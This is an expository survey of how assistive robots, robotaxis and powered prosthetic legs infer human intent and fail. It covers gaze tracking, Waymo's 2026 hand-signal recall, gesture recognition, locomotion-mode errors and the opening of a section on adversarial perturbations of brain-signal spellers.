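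In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) list several reasons a system can misread intent from gaze, including reflexive eye movements, distraction, stress, overlapping objects and imprecise trackers. They also quote a participant in an earlier interview study who was looking at the interviewer while thinking about the bottle behind them. A more accurate tracker would not help in that case, because the person was looking at the interviewer.

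Systems usually guard against stray glances with a dwell time, a set period for which the user must keep looking at an object before the system selects it. If the period is too short, stray glances still select objects. If it is too long, small tracking errors move the recorded gaze off the object before the time is up, and the system ignores a deliberate choice.

Fischer-Janzen and colleagues measured the second kind of failure. Twenty-four people without motor impairments wore tracking glasses and chose objects for a robot arm to act on by looking at them. An experimenter sitting behind them watched their gaze on a screen and started the arm's pre-programmed movements. This let the researchers check afterwards how automatic software would have interpreted the same gaze. With a dwell time of half a second, the software would have registered about 70% of the choices.

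Small objects were the main problem. In the last second or so before the robot moved, the recorded gaze missed the piece of food altogether seven times and the fork five times, but never missed the bottle or the cup. The tracker was accurate to 0.6 degrees, or about 9 millimetres at the far end of the arm's reach, and the fork's handle was less than a centimetre wide. The food was also harder to track because it lay closest to the participants. They turned their heads to look left or right but tended to lower only their eyes to look down, and the glasses measured gaze less well near the edge of their view. People who can't move their heads would presumably have this difficulty in every direction.

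The researchers also showed a video of the system to 34 people in an online survey: 14 with severe motor disabilities, nine relatives or friends and 11 medical professionals. Seventeen thought that they, or the person they cared for, could use it every day. Three thought they could not, and the rest gave no answer. Respondents most wanted help with eating and drinking. The people with disabilities also asked for an arm that could pick things up from the floor, press the button for a lift or an electric door, open a bottle, do their hair or make-up, and scratch an itch.

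This puts their first choice, eating, among the tasks that the tracker handled worst. Eating also involves a robot moving a fork near someone's face in response to a glance.

People who had sat in front of the robot worried that it might choose the wrong thing, which none of the survey respondents asked about. One feared triggering the wrong action by looking at the wrong object, and two didn't know whether looking away would make the robot stop. The second concern matters a great deal for someone whose eyes are their only control, because looking away might mean "stop" or nothing.

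A later prototype is meant to distinguish looking at an object from choosing it. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms*, put small picture labels on objects, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup. The user looks at the label, which is smaller than the cup and so harder to select by accident. Software then compares the view from the user's glasses with the view from a camera meant for the robot, finds the same object in both, and sends the robot an instruction for what to do with it.

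One member of the research team tested this at a table, without moving an actual arm. When the glasses and the robot's camera faced the same three objects, the software sent 34 messages for 74 choices, and 97.1% of the messages named the right object and task. More than half the choices produced no message, which the researchers consider a minor drawback because each attempt took about a quarter of a second and the user could look again.

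The more serious failure came when the user faced away from the robot, towards a different set of objects. The software should have sent no messages, but it sent them for 45 of 95 choices, and for 61 of 98 when the researchers removed the labels from the robot's side. It had matched objects such as the user's fork to similar ones in front of the robot. The abstract's claim of correct interpretation in "up to 97.9%" of measurements comes from this test, in which every message was a false alarm. The researchers attribute the errors to a threshold that required too few matching details, and they have since raised it. They do not report repeating the test.

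### Judging gaze from a photograph

All these systems require the user to wear a tracker or sit in front of one. A household robot could instead use an ordinary camera to capture the person's face and a vision-language model, the kind of AI that Casper uses, to infer what they are looking at. The model would have to distinguish the direction of the eyes from the direction of the head.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. They took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table, looking at one of the two to four objects on it. In some he held his head however he liked, in others he turned it towards the object he was looking at, and in the rest he kept it pointed at one object and moved only his eyes to look at the others. The models had to choose from a list which object he was looking at.

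The table gives the percentage of correct answers for photographs in which the man held his head naturally. The human scores come from 59 people who saw a similar set of pilot photographs. Gaze-LLE is a model built specifically to find what people are looking at.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| Gaze-LLE | 78 | 67 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 46 | 31 |
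| Random guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

To find out why the models scored poorly, the researchers compared photographs that differed only in where the eyes pointed. A model that used the eyes should have changed its answer. All five vision-language models in the main study gave the same answer for different gaze targets more often than chance would explain, and all did better when the head and eyes pointed to the same object. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, chose the object in front of the man's head more often than the one he was looking at. A further test found no sign that the eyes affected these two models' answers.

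Sharper images did not help GPT-5.2, and people did well with the same low-resolution images. Telling the models how to solve the task made almost no difference. But following the direction of the head can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did worse than people when the head pointed to the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, since it probably includes few photographs in which the eyes are clearly visible and point in a different direction from the head. To test this, they trained Gaze-LLE on 70% of their own pictures. Its accuracy on such photographs that it had not seen rose from 16% to 34%. More suitable data evidently helps, but accuracy is still low. The same three people also appear throughout the pictures, so some of the gain may not carry over to other faces.

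The researchers don't know how often people's head and eyes point in different directions in daily life. For most people, this may be uncommon enough that head direction is a fair guide to where they are looking. But someone who can't turn their head looks around using only their eyes, so a robot that tracks head direction would register them as looking straight ahead all day.

### Newer models and special training

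Larger tests also show that general-purpose models are poor at reading gaze and that specialized training helps. *VL4Gaze*, by Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), contains 489,000 questions and answers about where people in photographs are looking. When choosing a person's gaze direction from eight options, GPT-5 was right 43.6% of the time, Claude 4 Opus 48.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.5%. A much smaller model reached 85.2% after training on the dataset.

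The small model could have earned that last score without learning to read eyes. The photographs come from GazeFollow, an older collection of mostly everyday scenes, in which the direction of the head often reveals where a person is looking. Gaze-LLE had already matched human performance on GazeFollow before Zhang and colleagues showed how badly it did when head and eyes pointed in different directions.

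In *LookAnything* (November 2026), Tang, Zhou and colleagues compare 33 vision-language models with one they trained for gaze. When the models had to choose from several options what a person was looking at, Grok 4.6 scored 50.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 51.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 60.9%. The gaze-trained model scored 76.4%, although it is small enough to run on modest hardware. The comparison includes no Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

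The gap almost closes on an easier question, whether a person is making eye contact with the camera, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4% and the gaze-trained model 84.7%. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, 2026) likewise found general models far behind specialised ones at locating the point a person is looking at, but much closer on social uses of gaze. A robot might therefore be able to tell that someone is looking at it, but struggle to tell which cup they look at next.

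Tang and colleagues also included questions that a model should refuse to answer because the description fitted more than one person in the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.8% on these, Gemini 3.7 Flash 62.1% and the gaze-trained model 80.5%. In a room with two people, a robot that doesn't notice this ambiguity could fetch a cup because a visitor, rather than its user, looked at it.

Even a model that matched people would make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests how reliably AI models answer questions that people find easy. Researchers first gave the questions to people and kept 136, on which individuals were right 90.8% of the time. The researchers attributed every miss to human error rather than an unclear question. With only two objects on the table, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study picked the wrong one about one time in 17.

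An assistant that reads its user's eyes makes the same judgement many times during a single meal, so even a small error rate adds up. In Aronson and Admoni's experiment, one misread glance was enough to send the arm to the wrong cup.

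## Hand signals and the Waymo recall of November 2026

A police officer standing in a junction can overrule a driver's plan by raising a hand. The driver has to obey, even though the officer did not choose the car's destination and may know nothing about its passenger. In a driverless taxi, the passenger and the officer share the overseer's role. The passenger chooses the destination, and the car must accept the officer's corrections. The officer has no controls inside the car, so a correction works only if the car's sensors and software recognize the gesture.

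On 19 November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, filed a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over how its cars handled intersections where a person directs traffic. The remedy was a software update, so the cars could stay in service.

### The officer the car lost sight of

The recall followed a collision. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but the officer was then "temporarily obstructed", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the accounts suggest that the officer stopped the car, something came between them, and the car drove on.

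The recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet, which Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that at least one press report gave 3,871. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The company says the update helps the cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency workers.

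If the car was following the officer's directions at the start of this incident, it had detected the officer, interpreted the gesture well enough and let it override its own plan. A car that disobeys an officer may fail at any of these steps, but here the problem arose when the officer was out of sight.

The software could still have failed in several ways at that point. It may have dropped the officer from its record of the scene, or kept the officer in the record but treated the order as expired. It may also have kept the order in memory but given priority to something else, such as a green light. Waymo's brief public account is consistent with all of these failures, and each would need a different repair.

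An invented example shows how a car's software can wrongly treat an officer's order to wait as ended. Suppose the software puts the probability that the order stands at 99%. It assumes that an officer who is still holding traffic will be visible in 98% of camera readings, and that one who has left will never be visible. One reading that shows no officer lowers the odds that the order still stands from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A second such reading lowers the probability to below 4%.

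But if a lorry has stopped in front of the officer, the camera won't show the officer, whether or not the order still stands, so the belief should stay near 99% until the lorry moves or something else changes. The software makes the same mistake as the assistant with the stuck eye tracker. The car needs an observation model that accounts for lorries blocking its view, because better gesture recognition would not help when no gesture is visible.

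Treating an order as permanent would not work either, because officers leave and traffic lights come back into use. A car that keeps waiting for a release signal from an officer who has left blocks the road. It therefore has to estimate how long orders usually last and what tends to end them, such as the officer waving its lane through.

### Other officers, and a school bus

Waymo's crash reports to the regulator describe other encounters with police. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13664* (2026), a Waymo car in Los Angeles was approaching a green light in January 2026 when it began to slow for a uniformed officer who was standing partly in the road and directing traffic. The car and an SUV then collided, causing damage but no reported injuries. If Waymo's account is accurate, its software could at least sometimes recognise an officer directing traffic and give the officer priority over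 a green light.

A crash in Austin in May is harder to interpret. Police were directing traffic when a driverless Waymo car stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove into the intersection. An officer had directed another car to enter from the side. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two cars hit each other, and tow trucks removed both. Waymo reported no injuries (NHTSA, *Report 30270-14977*, 2026).

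The Waymo waited for a gap in the traffic, as a driver would at an intersection with no officer, so it may have ignored the police and gone by the movement of other cars. But several officers were present, and one may have waved the Waymo forward while another sent the second car. We can't tell which happened because the report doesn't include any signal to the Waymo. It also doesn't mention a hidden officer or connect the crash to the November recall.

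The closest parallel involves school buses. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a fault in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again before it had turned off its lights or folded in its arm. Here too, the cars responded to the signal at first but stopped obeying it too soon, so a test that checked only whether they braked for the bus would have missed the fault.

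Bot Mutiny reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that Waymo finished installing a fix for its school bus incidents in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted came after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. This is a reason not to assume the hand-signal fault is solved just because every car has the new software.

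### Closed lanes and the traffic break

On the day it filed the hand-signal recall, Waymo filed another for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving in them. Rivers counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none of them caused a collision or an injury. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. It had taken its cars off freeways nationwide after California banned them from the state's freeways.

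Drivers must also change their plans at lane closures, where cones and signs usually take the place of an officer. Waymo's earlier filing about freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), attributes the fault to cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. A car with the first problem may have identified the zone and driven in anyway to avoid something else. More training pictures of cones would do little to fix that, though they might help a car that failed to recognise the zone. The public descriptions of the hand-signal recall do not distinguish between these two problems.

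The best-known incident of that month, which belongs to neither of these groups, happened on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris, which officers call a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars usually make one by turning on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass. A Waymo car reached the line of stopped traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back into line.

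Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, dates this to Friday, 6 November, but Rivers places it a day after three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. Those appear to be the three incidents of 9 November, which would make the date the 10th.

The officers conveyed their order through the position and movement of their cars, not through hand signals. The software could have identified every patrol car and flashing light correctly but treated the cars as slow vehicles to overtake. It could also have recognized that the police were holding traffic but given this too little weight. A video of the Waymo edging forward would look the same in both cases. Hogan was also confused by a first traffic break but slowed down and stayed behind the police, which shows that a driver who does not understand an order can still be cautious around the person giving it.

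Waymo defends its technology mainly by citing its crash record. According to Rivers, the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, replacing human drivers with Waymo cars would prevent many injuries. But crash rates are a poor measure of whether a car obeys directions. Neither the car on Interstate 280 nor the 11 cars in closed lanes hit anything, so these events would not make the crash record worse. An officer who has sent a crew onto the road needs to know that traffic will stay back, however good the cars are at avoiding people.

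### Can AI models read traffic gestures?

Public accounts of these incidents do not show how well Waymo's software recognises gestures. Researchers have tested other AI models on the same kind of task under controlled conditions, where they know which gesture each person made.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (April 2025), Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested general-purpose vision-language models, with no special training for the task, on videos of people making traffic gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and hailing a car. Some gestures were acted and others came from real traffic. The researchers compared the models with a baseline that used expert descriptions of the gestures.

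They scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the gesture "stop", precision is the share of the model's "stop" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real stop gestures it finds. Suppose a set of videos contains 50 stop gestures, and a model answers "stop" 50 times but is right 20 times. Its precision and recall are both 0.4, and so is its F1 score. The models in the study scored between 0.14 and 0.39, while the expert baseline scored 0.70.

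Even the baseline was far from perfect, which suggests that some of the difficulty came from the gestures themselves or from putting them into words. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the study is good evidence that a model able to describe a street scene fluently could not be trusted to obey the gestures of the people in it.

Another early project, *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (August 2025), examined why such mistakes happen. The researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that was already dated, and studied its written explanations alongside the videos. The causes included the gesture's visibility, the pedestrian's behaviour, what else was going on and the street conditions. Several of these have little to do with the shape of the hand. For example, a person who waves while stepping back from the kerb probably means "go ahead", but the same wave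 from someone stepping into the road may mean "wait for me".

### From the right label to the right action

Software that labels a gesture correctly can still do the wrong thing, because it also has to work out who the gesture is for, whether the person has the authority to give it, how long it applies and what to do if it conflicts with another rule. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer sends it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive.

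SafeGesture (August 2026) tests whether a recognised gesture leads to the right safety action. An ordinary recognition score doesn't measure this, because it usually treats all wrong labels alike, even though mistaking "stop" for "go" could kill someone while mistaking a hailing gesture for "reverse" may delay a car.

The right action also depends on how sure the software is. Let p be the probability that an officer is waving this car forward, and 1 − p the probability that the wave is for the next lane. Call the cost of driving off wrongly C and the cost of waiting needlessly D. Driving off has the lower expected cost only if

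p > C / (C + D)

If a wrong start is 100 times as bad as a needless wait, the car should go only when the probability that the wave means "go" is above 99%. At 90%, the car should still wait, even though "go" is by far the most likely meaning. Software that passes on only the most likely label discards the probability the car needs to make this choice.

A car that always waits until it is 99% sure may hold up an ambulance, and then needless waiting can do harm. The harm from a wrong decision depends on the situation, so using the same threshold at every intersection would also be a mistake.

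### Where a finger points

Officers also point, for example to show a driver which lane to take. Pointing is also an everyday way to tell a household robot which cup to fetch. Researchers now test it separately, as in EgoPoint-Bench (April 2026). Pointing is difficult to interpret partly because a small error in angle becomes a larger error in position as distance grows. If software misjudges the direction of an arm by five degrees, its estimate is off by about 17 centimetres at two metres, enough to pick the wrong cup, and by about 3.5 metres at 40 metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane.

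A system that draws one line from the hand and picks the nearest object hides this error. MIGU (September 2026) instead represents uncertainty about where the person is pointing. The value of doing so is easiest to see in a textbook calculation, which is not specific to MIGU. The software gives each object a likelihood that falls as the object gets farther from the line of the arm:

P(o | g) ∝ exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

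Here θ is the angle between the pointing line and object g, and σ is the typical size of the pointing error. Suppose one cup is 4 degrees off the line and another is 8 degrees off, and the person was equally likely to want either. If the typical error is 5 degrees, the nearer cup has a probability of about 72%. If the designers assume an error of 2 degrees instead, the probability rises to more than 99%. A robot would fetch the cup without asking at 99%, but it has good reason to ask at 72%.

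Even a well-chosen σ does not account for a constant error. Some people aim by lining up a fingertip with one eye, and software that follows the line of their forearm will misread them however often they point. A person who notices this can name the cup or pick it up instead of pointing.

An officer in a busy intersection has fewer ways to correct a misunderstanding. Waymo's remote operators could in principle give officers a second way to communicate with the car, but the highway patrol said it had no contact with the company before or after the traffic break on Interstate 280. Officers there corrected the car by blocking its path with a patrol car.

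## Powered prosthetic legs that misjudge the next step

The officers on Interstate 280 had time to move a patrol car and correct the Waymo. The wearer of a powered prosthetic leg, who is both its user and its overseer, has much less time. If the leg prepares for a stair when the wearer means to walk on level ground, the foot may land before they can do anything except try to stay upright.

People who have lost a leg above the knee already fall often. *Factors leading to falls in transfemoral prosthesis users* cites surveys in which they stumbled 2.5 to 4.4 times and fell 1 to 1.8 times in four weeks, on average. According to *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis*, nearly all artificial knees on sale are passive, meaning they can't add energy to a step. A powered knee has a motor that can help its wearer climb stairs but can also throw them off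 balance if it acts at the wrong moment.

### From muscle signals to a control mode

*Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015) divides the control of a powered leg into three levels. The top level identifies what the wearer is doing, such as standing, walking on level ground or going down stairs. The middle level tracks how far through the step they are and chooses how the joint should behave, and the bottom level drives the motor. Engineers call the top level's task locomotion-mode recognition. It is intent inference with a short list of possible goals, usually level walking and going up or down a ramp or stairs.

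In many of these legs, the middle level makes the knee behave like a spring with a damper:

torque = −K × (θ − θ₀) − B × ω

θ is the knee angle and ω is its rate of change. K is the stiffness of the spring, θ₀ is the spring's resting angle, and B is how strongly the damper resists movement. Each mode has its own values of K, θ₀ and B for each phase of the step. If the software misidentifies the mode, it loads the wrong values, and the knee may stay too straight or bend too far.

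Sensors in the leg measure its movement and the load on it. Electrodes on what remains of the thigh can add electromyographic (EMG) signals, the small voltages that muscles produce when they contract. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* (Fleming, Stafford and colleagues, 2021) reports that software does better with both kinds of signal than with either alone, and that EMG signals are especially useful for predicting a change of mode.

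Liu, Zhang and Huang (2017), in *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition*, describe a typical system. It records signals from seven thigh muscles and the forces on the leg, and splits the recordings into overlapping 160-millisecond windows. For each window, it calculates features such as the average strength of a muscle signal and how often the signal crosses zero. Because muscle activity changes a lot during a step, the system has a separate classifier for each of five phases. Each classifier picks one of five locomotion modes, and a majority vote over several decisions smooths out brief errors.

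### Mistakes made on purpose

NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes an experiment in which Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang programmed a powered knee to make recognition errors. Five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations walked on it. The researchers imposed four types of error, for different lengths of time and at different phases of the step. They asked the participants how stable they felt and measured their movements. The researchers knew exactly which error had occurred and when, unlike anyone studying the Waymo recall.

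People did not notice some of the errors at all, especially brief ones and those that came when they had no weight on the prosthetic leg. They were more likely to notice errors that lasted longer or came while the leg was carrying them. The errors that disturbed people's balance also tended to cause a large change in the mechanical work done at the knee:

work = ∫ torque × ω dt

A powered knee does positive work when it adds energy to the step and negative work when it absorbs energy. If it is in the wrong mode, it may push when the wearer needs it to cushion their weight, or fail to push when they need it to lift them.

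The laboratory also described tests with two amputees in an account published by Xsens, whose motion sensors it used. The researchers used readings from 17 sensors to calculate angular momentum, which measures how strongly the whole body is rotating forwards or backwards. In one example, a 100-millisecond error at heel contact left the wearer's angular momentum unchanged, but a 300-millisecond error at the same point pitched their body forwards.

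Zhang, Liu and Huang proposed judging recognition software by its "critical errors", those that disturb the wearer's balance. Their results also suggest that, besides improving recognition, engineers can make a leg safer by limiting how much a wrong guess changes the work done at the knee. Huang said the team would look for ways to do this. Fu and colleagues took a similar approach when they limited their robot arm to 10% of the control.

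### The right mode at the wrong time

A leg can also recognise the right mode but switch to it too early or too late. Zhang, Liu and Huang tested this in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* (2015) with five able-bodied people and two amputees, who each had at least ten hours of practice on the powered knee. Participants walked on and off a ramp in a safety harness while software changed the mode at one of ten moments, ranging from a full stride before the prosthetic foot reached the new surface to a full stride after. Each person made 120 transitions.

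The team found that each transition had a safe window for switching, about three or four phases long, rather than the single correct moment they had previously assumed. For the able-bodied participants, the window opened as weight was coming off the prosthetic leg on the old surface and lasted until the foot landed on the new one. The amputees' window was nearly the same. If a prediction is uncertain, the recognition software therefore has a little time to collect more evidence before the leg must switch.

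Nobody had to stop, even when the leg switched modes outside the window, but some switches made people feel unstable. In one trial, the leg left its ramp-descent mode too late, when the amputee was already standing on level ground. The knee bent too far, and about 400 milliseconds later his angular momentum left its normal range. Participants reported feeling unstable whenever their angular momentum left that range, but sometimes also when it looked normal, so a leg that relied on its own motion sensors to detect instability could miss some of it.

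How much a change in work matters depends on the phase of the step. When the two amputees started up the ramp and the leg switched very late, the work done at the knee changed by 0.009 joules per kilogram of body weight while the prosthetic leg alone was supporting them, and by 0.122 joules per kilogram early in the following swing. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, those changes are about 0.6 joules and 8.5 joules. Only the smaller change, while the prosthetic leg was supporting them, fell outside the range that people had tolerated in the earlier experiment.

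Zhang and colleagues suggest blocking each kind of switch during the phases in which it upsets people's balance, so that a false alarm in those phases would have no effect. But the rule might also delay a leg that had already entered the wrong mode from switching back. The researchers did not test stairs, because their prototype knee could not bend far enough. They expect mistimed switches to be more serious there, since a wearer could trip on a step.

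### When muscle signals drift

Recognition software learns from recordings of the leg's wearer, and those recordings can go out of date. If an electrode slips, the same muscle activity produces a different signal, so the observation model is wrong. If the muscles tire, or the wearer is still getting used to the leg, the activity itself changes, so the behaviour model is wrong. In both cases, the software can start to misread the wearer's intentions even though they haven't changed.

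Repeated calibration would help, but it takes time. Liu and colleagues tried software that retrains itself while the person walks. It measures the uncertainty of each decision by its entropy, as Gopinath and colleagues' sip-and-puff assistant did:

E = −Σ p(k) × ln p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of mode k. If the entropy is low enough, the software treats its own answer as correct and adds the reading to its training data. The researchers set the threshold at 0.6. With five modes, an answer qualifies if its probability is at least about 86% and the other four share the rest equally.

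One amputee tested this on a powered leg, alternating between ten trials with the adaptive software and ten with a fixed version. He wasn't told which was which. Halfway through, he took off the socket that held the electrodes and put it back on, and the researchers warmed the room from 19 to 23 degrees. He pressed a button whenever he felt unstable.

| | Fixed software | Adaptive software |
|---|---|---|
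| Accuracy within a mode, before the break | 93.5–95.2% | 93.5–95.2% |
| Accuracy within a mode, last trial | 82.4% | 94.3% |
| Missed transitions, all trials | 7 | 2 |
| Times he felt unstable | 4 | 0 |

The adaptive software did not help straight away. Its accuracy also fell below 90% in the first trial after the break, when it missed both transitions, and it took about 25 minutes of walking to recover. Most users take the prosthesis off every night, so the software might be least accurate each morning.

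The method also cannot independently check what the wearer wanted. Suppose a slipped electrode makes the readings for going downstairs closely resemble those for level walking. The software would add those readings to its examples of level walking, and retraining would reinforce the mistake, as repeated readings did with the stuck eye tracker.

This did not happen in the ten trials, but they took place on a single day and included similar numbers of steps on each terrain. Daily life involves far more level walking, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the method would perform with that imbalance.

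### What an accuracy score leaves out

*Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* (Hu, Rouse and Hargrove, 2018) distinguishes errors at transitions between activities from steady-state errors, which happen while the wearer continues the same activity. Transition errors are more likely to cause injury, for example at the top of a staircase, but wearers find steady-state errors harder to anticipate and more frustrating.

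Transitions are rare, so a single accuracy score can hide failures to predict them. *A Deep Learning Framework With Domain Generalization and Few-Shot Learning* (Anselmino, Simon and Hargrove, 2025) used recordings from amputees walking on two generations of a powered leg. In the older leg's data, 1,377 of 32,990 heel strikes marked a change of mode. Software that always predicted "no change" would be right 95.8% of the time but miss every transition.

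Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the two rates separately. In an earlier test on recordings from two able-bodied people and one amputee, fixed software missed 8 to 12 of each person's 80 transitions, while the adaptive methods missed 3 to 6. For the amputee, the fixed software's accuracy within a mode fell from 92.7% to 85.1% over ten trials, while the adaptive methods stayed around 90%.

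An accuracy score can also make software look more dangerous than it is. In the test on the powered leg, the software made a decision about every 50 milliseconds. At 95% accuracy, that is about one wrong decision per second, yet the wearer never reported feeling unstable before the break. Some errors can't affect the wearer. Anselmino and colleagues' legs used the same settings for level walking and for walking up a ramp, so confusing the two did not change how the leg behaved. When the researchers stopped counting that confusion as an error, the median score at heel strike on the newer leg rose from 87.6% to 92.4%.

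In *Simultaneous Locomotion Mode Classification and Continuous Gait Phase Estimation for Transtibial Prostheses* (2024), software for a below-knee prosthetic leg correctly classified able-bodied people's movement 99.1% of the time when they walked steadily. In every error, it mistook one walking speed for another that differed by 0.2 metres per second. Such errors are probably much less serious than mistaking a staircase for a flat floor, but an accuracy score counts both the same.

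The more recent *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* (Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan, 2025) focused on transitions and involved five people whose prostheses attach to an implant in the thigh bone. The implant removes the need for a socket, which can rub against electrodes and shift them, but many people with such implants have short residual limbs and little muscle left to record from.

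The software's error rate averaged 5.7% on recordings and 11.6% in real time. The real-time figure covers only the period around transitions, so it isn't comparable with error rates for steady walking, which the study did not report separately. The average for individual participants ranged from 1.2% to 23%.

The software was also often late. On average, it detected the start of a stair climb 1.1 seconds after the ideal moment to switch modes. With that delay, a powered leg would probably still be in walking mode when the foot reached the step. Some of the delay may come from the measurement, because an experimenter marked each transition by pressing a key. The software also made predictions only when the heel landed or the toe left the ground.

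None of these errors could have made anyone stumble, because the participants wore their own unpowered legs and only the experimenter saw the predictions. The study measured how often the software misread people, but not how often its errors would have put them at risk. A powered leg would also change how the participants moved and used their muscles, which could make recognition easier or harder.

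### Should the wearer choose the mode?

The alternative is to let the wearer choose. Tucker and colleagues' 2015 review reported that many commercial devices relied on manual switching. Wearers pressed a button on a key fob or made a special movement, such as bouncing up and down on Ottobock's C-Leg knee. Anselmino and colleagues say that manual switching can be reliable, but wearers may find it unnatural and cumbersome.

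A leg that changes mode only on command won't suddenly prepare for stairs in the middle of a corridor, so manual switching removes most of the steady-state errors that wearers find hard to anticipate. It does not prevent missed transitions, since someone carrying shopping may forget to use the fob at the top of a staircase. Wearers can also press the wrong button, much as joystick users give commands they don't mean.

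In 2021, Fleming and colleagues still described mode changes in commercial robotic legs as manual. By 2025, according to Ahkami and colleagues, Össur's Power Knee was using motion and load sensors with fixed rules to detect changes in terrain and adjust its mode. No commercial leg yet used muscle signals, and some still required the user to make an unnatural hip movement to switch from descending stairs to walking.

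Researchers are also trying to make the change of mode less abrupt. Cortino, Cheng and Gregg (2026), in *Controlling Powered Prosthesis Joint Impedance Over Continuous Stance Transitions*, replace the switch with a weighted average of the walking and stair settings, which shifts gradually while the foot is on the ground. Two amputees tried it in a pilot study. The method resembles the blending used in robot arms, except that both commands come from the leg's own software. It assumes that the software has already correctly identified the coming transition, so it could make a correct switch smoother but would not prevent a wrong one.

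For now, the case for fully automatic recognition is weak. In 2018, Hu and colleagues put the best real-time error rates at about 4% and said they had to fall further before people could rely on them for long periods. At that rate, if the software made one prediction per step, someone who takes 2,000 steps a day on the prosthetic leg would experience about 80 wrong predictions a day. Most might be harmless, but nobody has measured how many would disturb a wearer's balance over months at home.

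A leg could switch automatically between level walking and going up a ramp, where a mistake may have no effect, but require stronger evidence or a deliberate signal before entering or leaving stair descent. In Liu and colleagues' test, the wearer felt unstable four times, three times while going down stairs and once while going down a ramp.

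## Deliberate attacks on brain and muscle signals

A slipped electrode can make a powered leg misread its wearer, but the error is accidental and often comes at a harmless moment. An attacker could choose both the error and its timing. Security researchers have studied this threat mainly in devices that read brain signals. They have found that a change too small to see on a chart of the signal, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a device carry out a command its user never gave.

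### Why a tiny change can be enough

Recognition software uses a recording to score each possible command, then picks the command with the highest score. In the simplest design, it computes each score by multiplying every number in the recording by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a recording has 10,000 numbers, every weight is +1 or −1, and interference shifts each number up or down by 0.01. If the shifts are random, most cancel out, and the score typically changes by about 1 (0.01 times the square root of 10,000). But if an attacker chooses the direction of each shift to raise the score, it rises by 100.

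Ordinary electrical noise and deliberate interference with the same energy may look alike on a chart, but the deliberate interference has a hundred times the effect. A device can therefore work well despite ordinary noise and still be easy to attack.

### Two ways to type with brain signals

A brain-computer speller lets people type by attending to characters on a screen. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and software works out which character the person wants. Some users have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, and have no other effective way to communicate. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show that an attacker could make both main types of speller produce a character the attacker chose.

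The first type, the P300 speller, shows 36 characters in six rows and six columns. The rows and columns flash one at a time while the person looks at the character they want. When a flash includes that character, the brain produces a small rise in voltage, the P300, about 250 to 500 milliseconds later. The software finds the row and the column with the strongest responses and types the character where they cross. The speller repeats the flashes to make its choice more reliable, and with 15 repeats, each character takes 31.5 seconds.

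In a flicker speller (its technical name is SSVEP speller), 40 characters all flicker at once, each at its own rate between 8 and 15.8 times a second. Looking at one of them produces brain signals that oscillate at the same rate. The software chooses

f* = the rate f with the highest ρ(X, Y_f)

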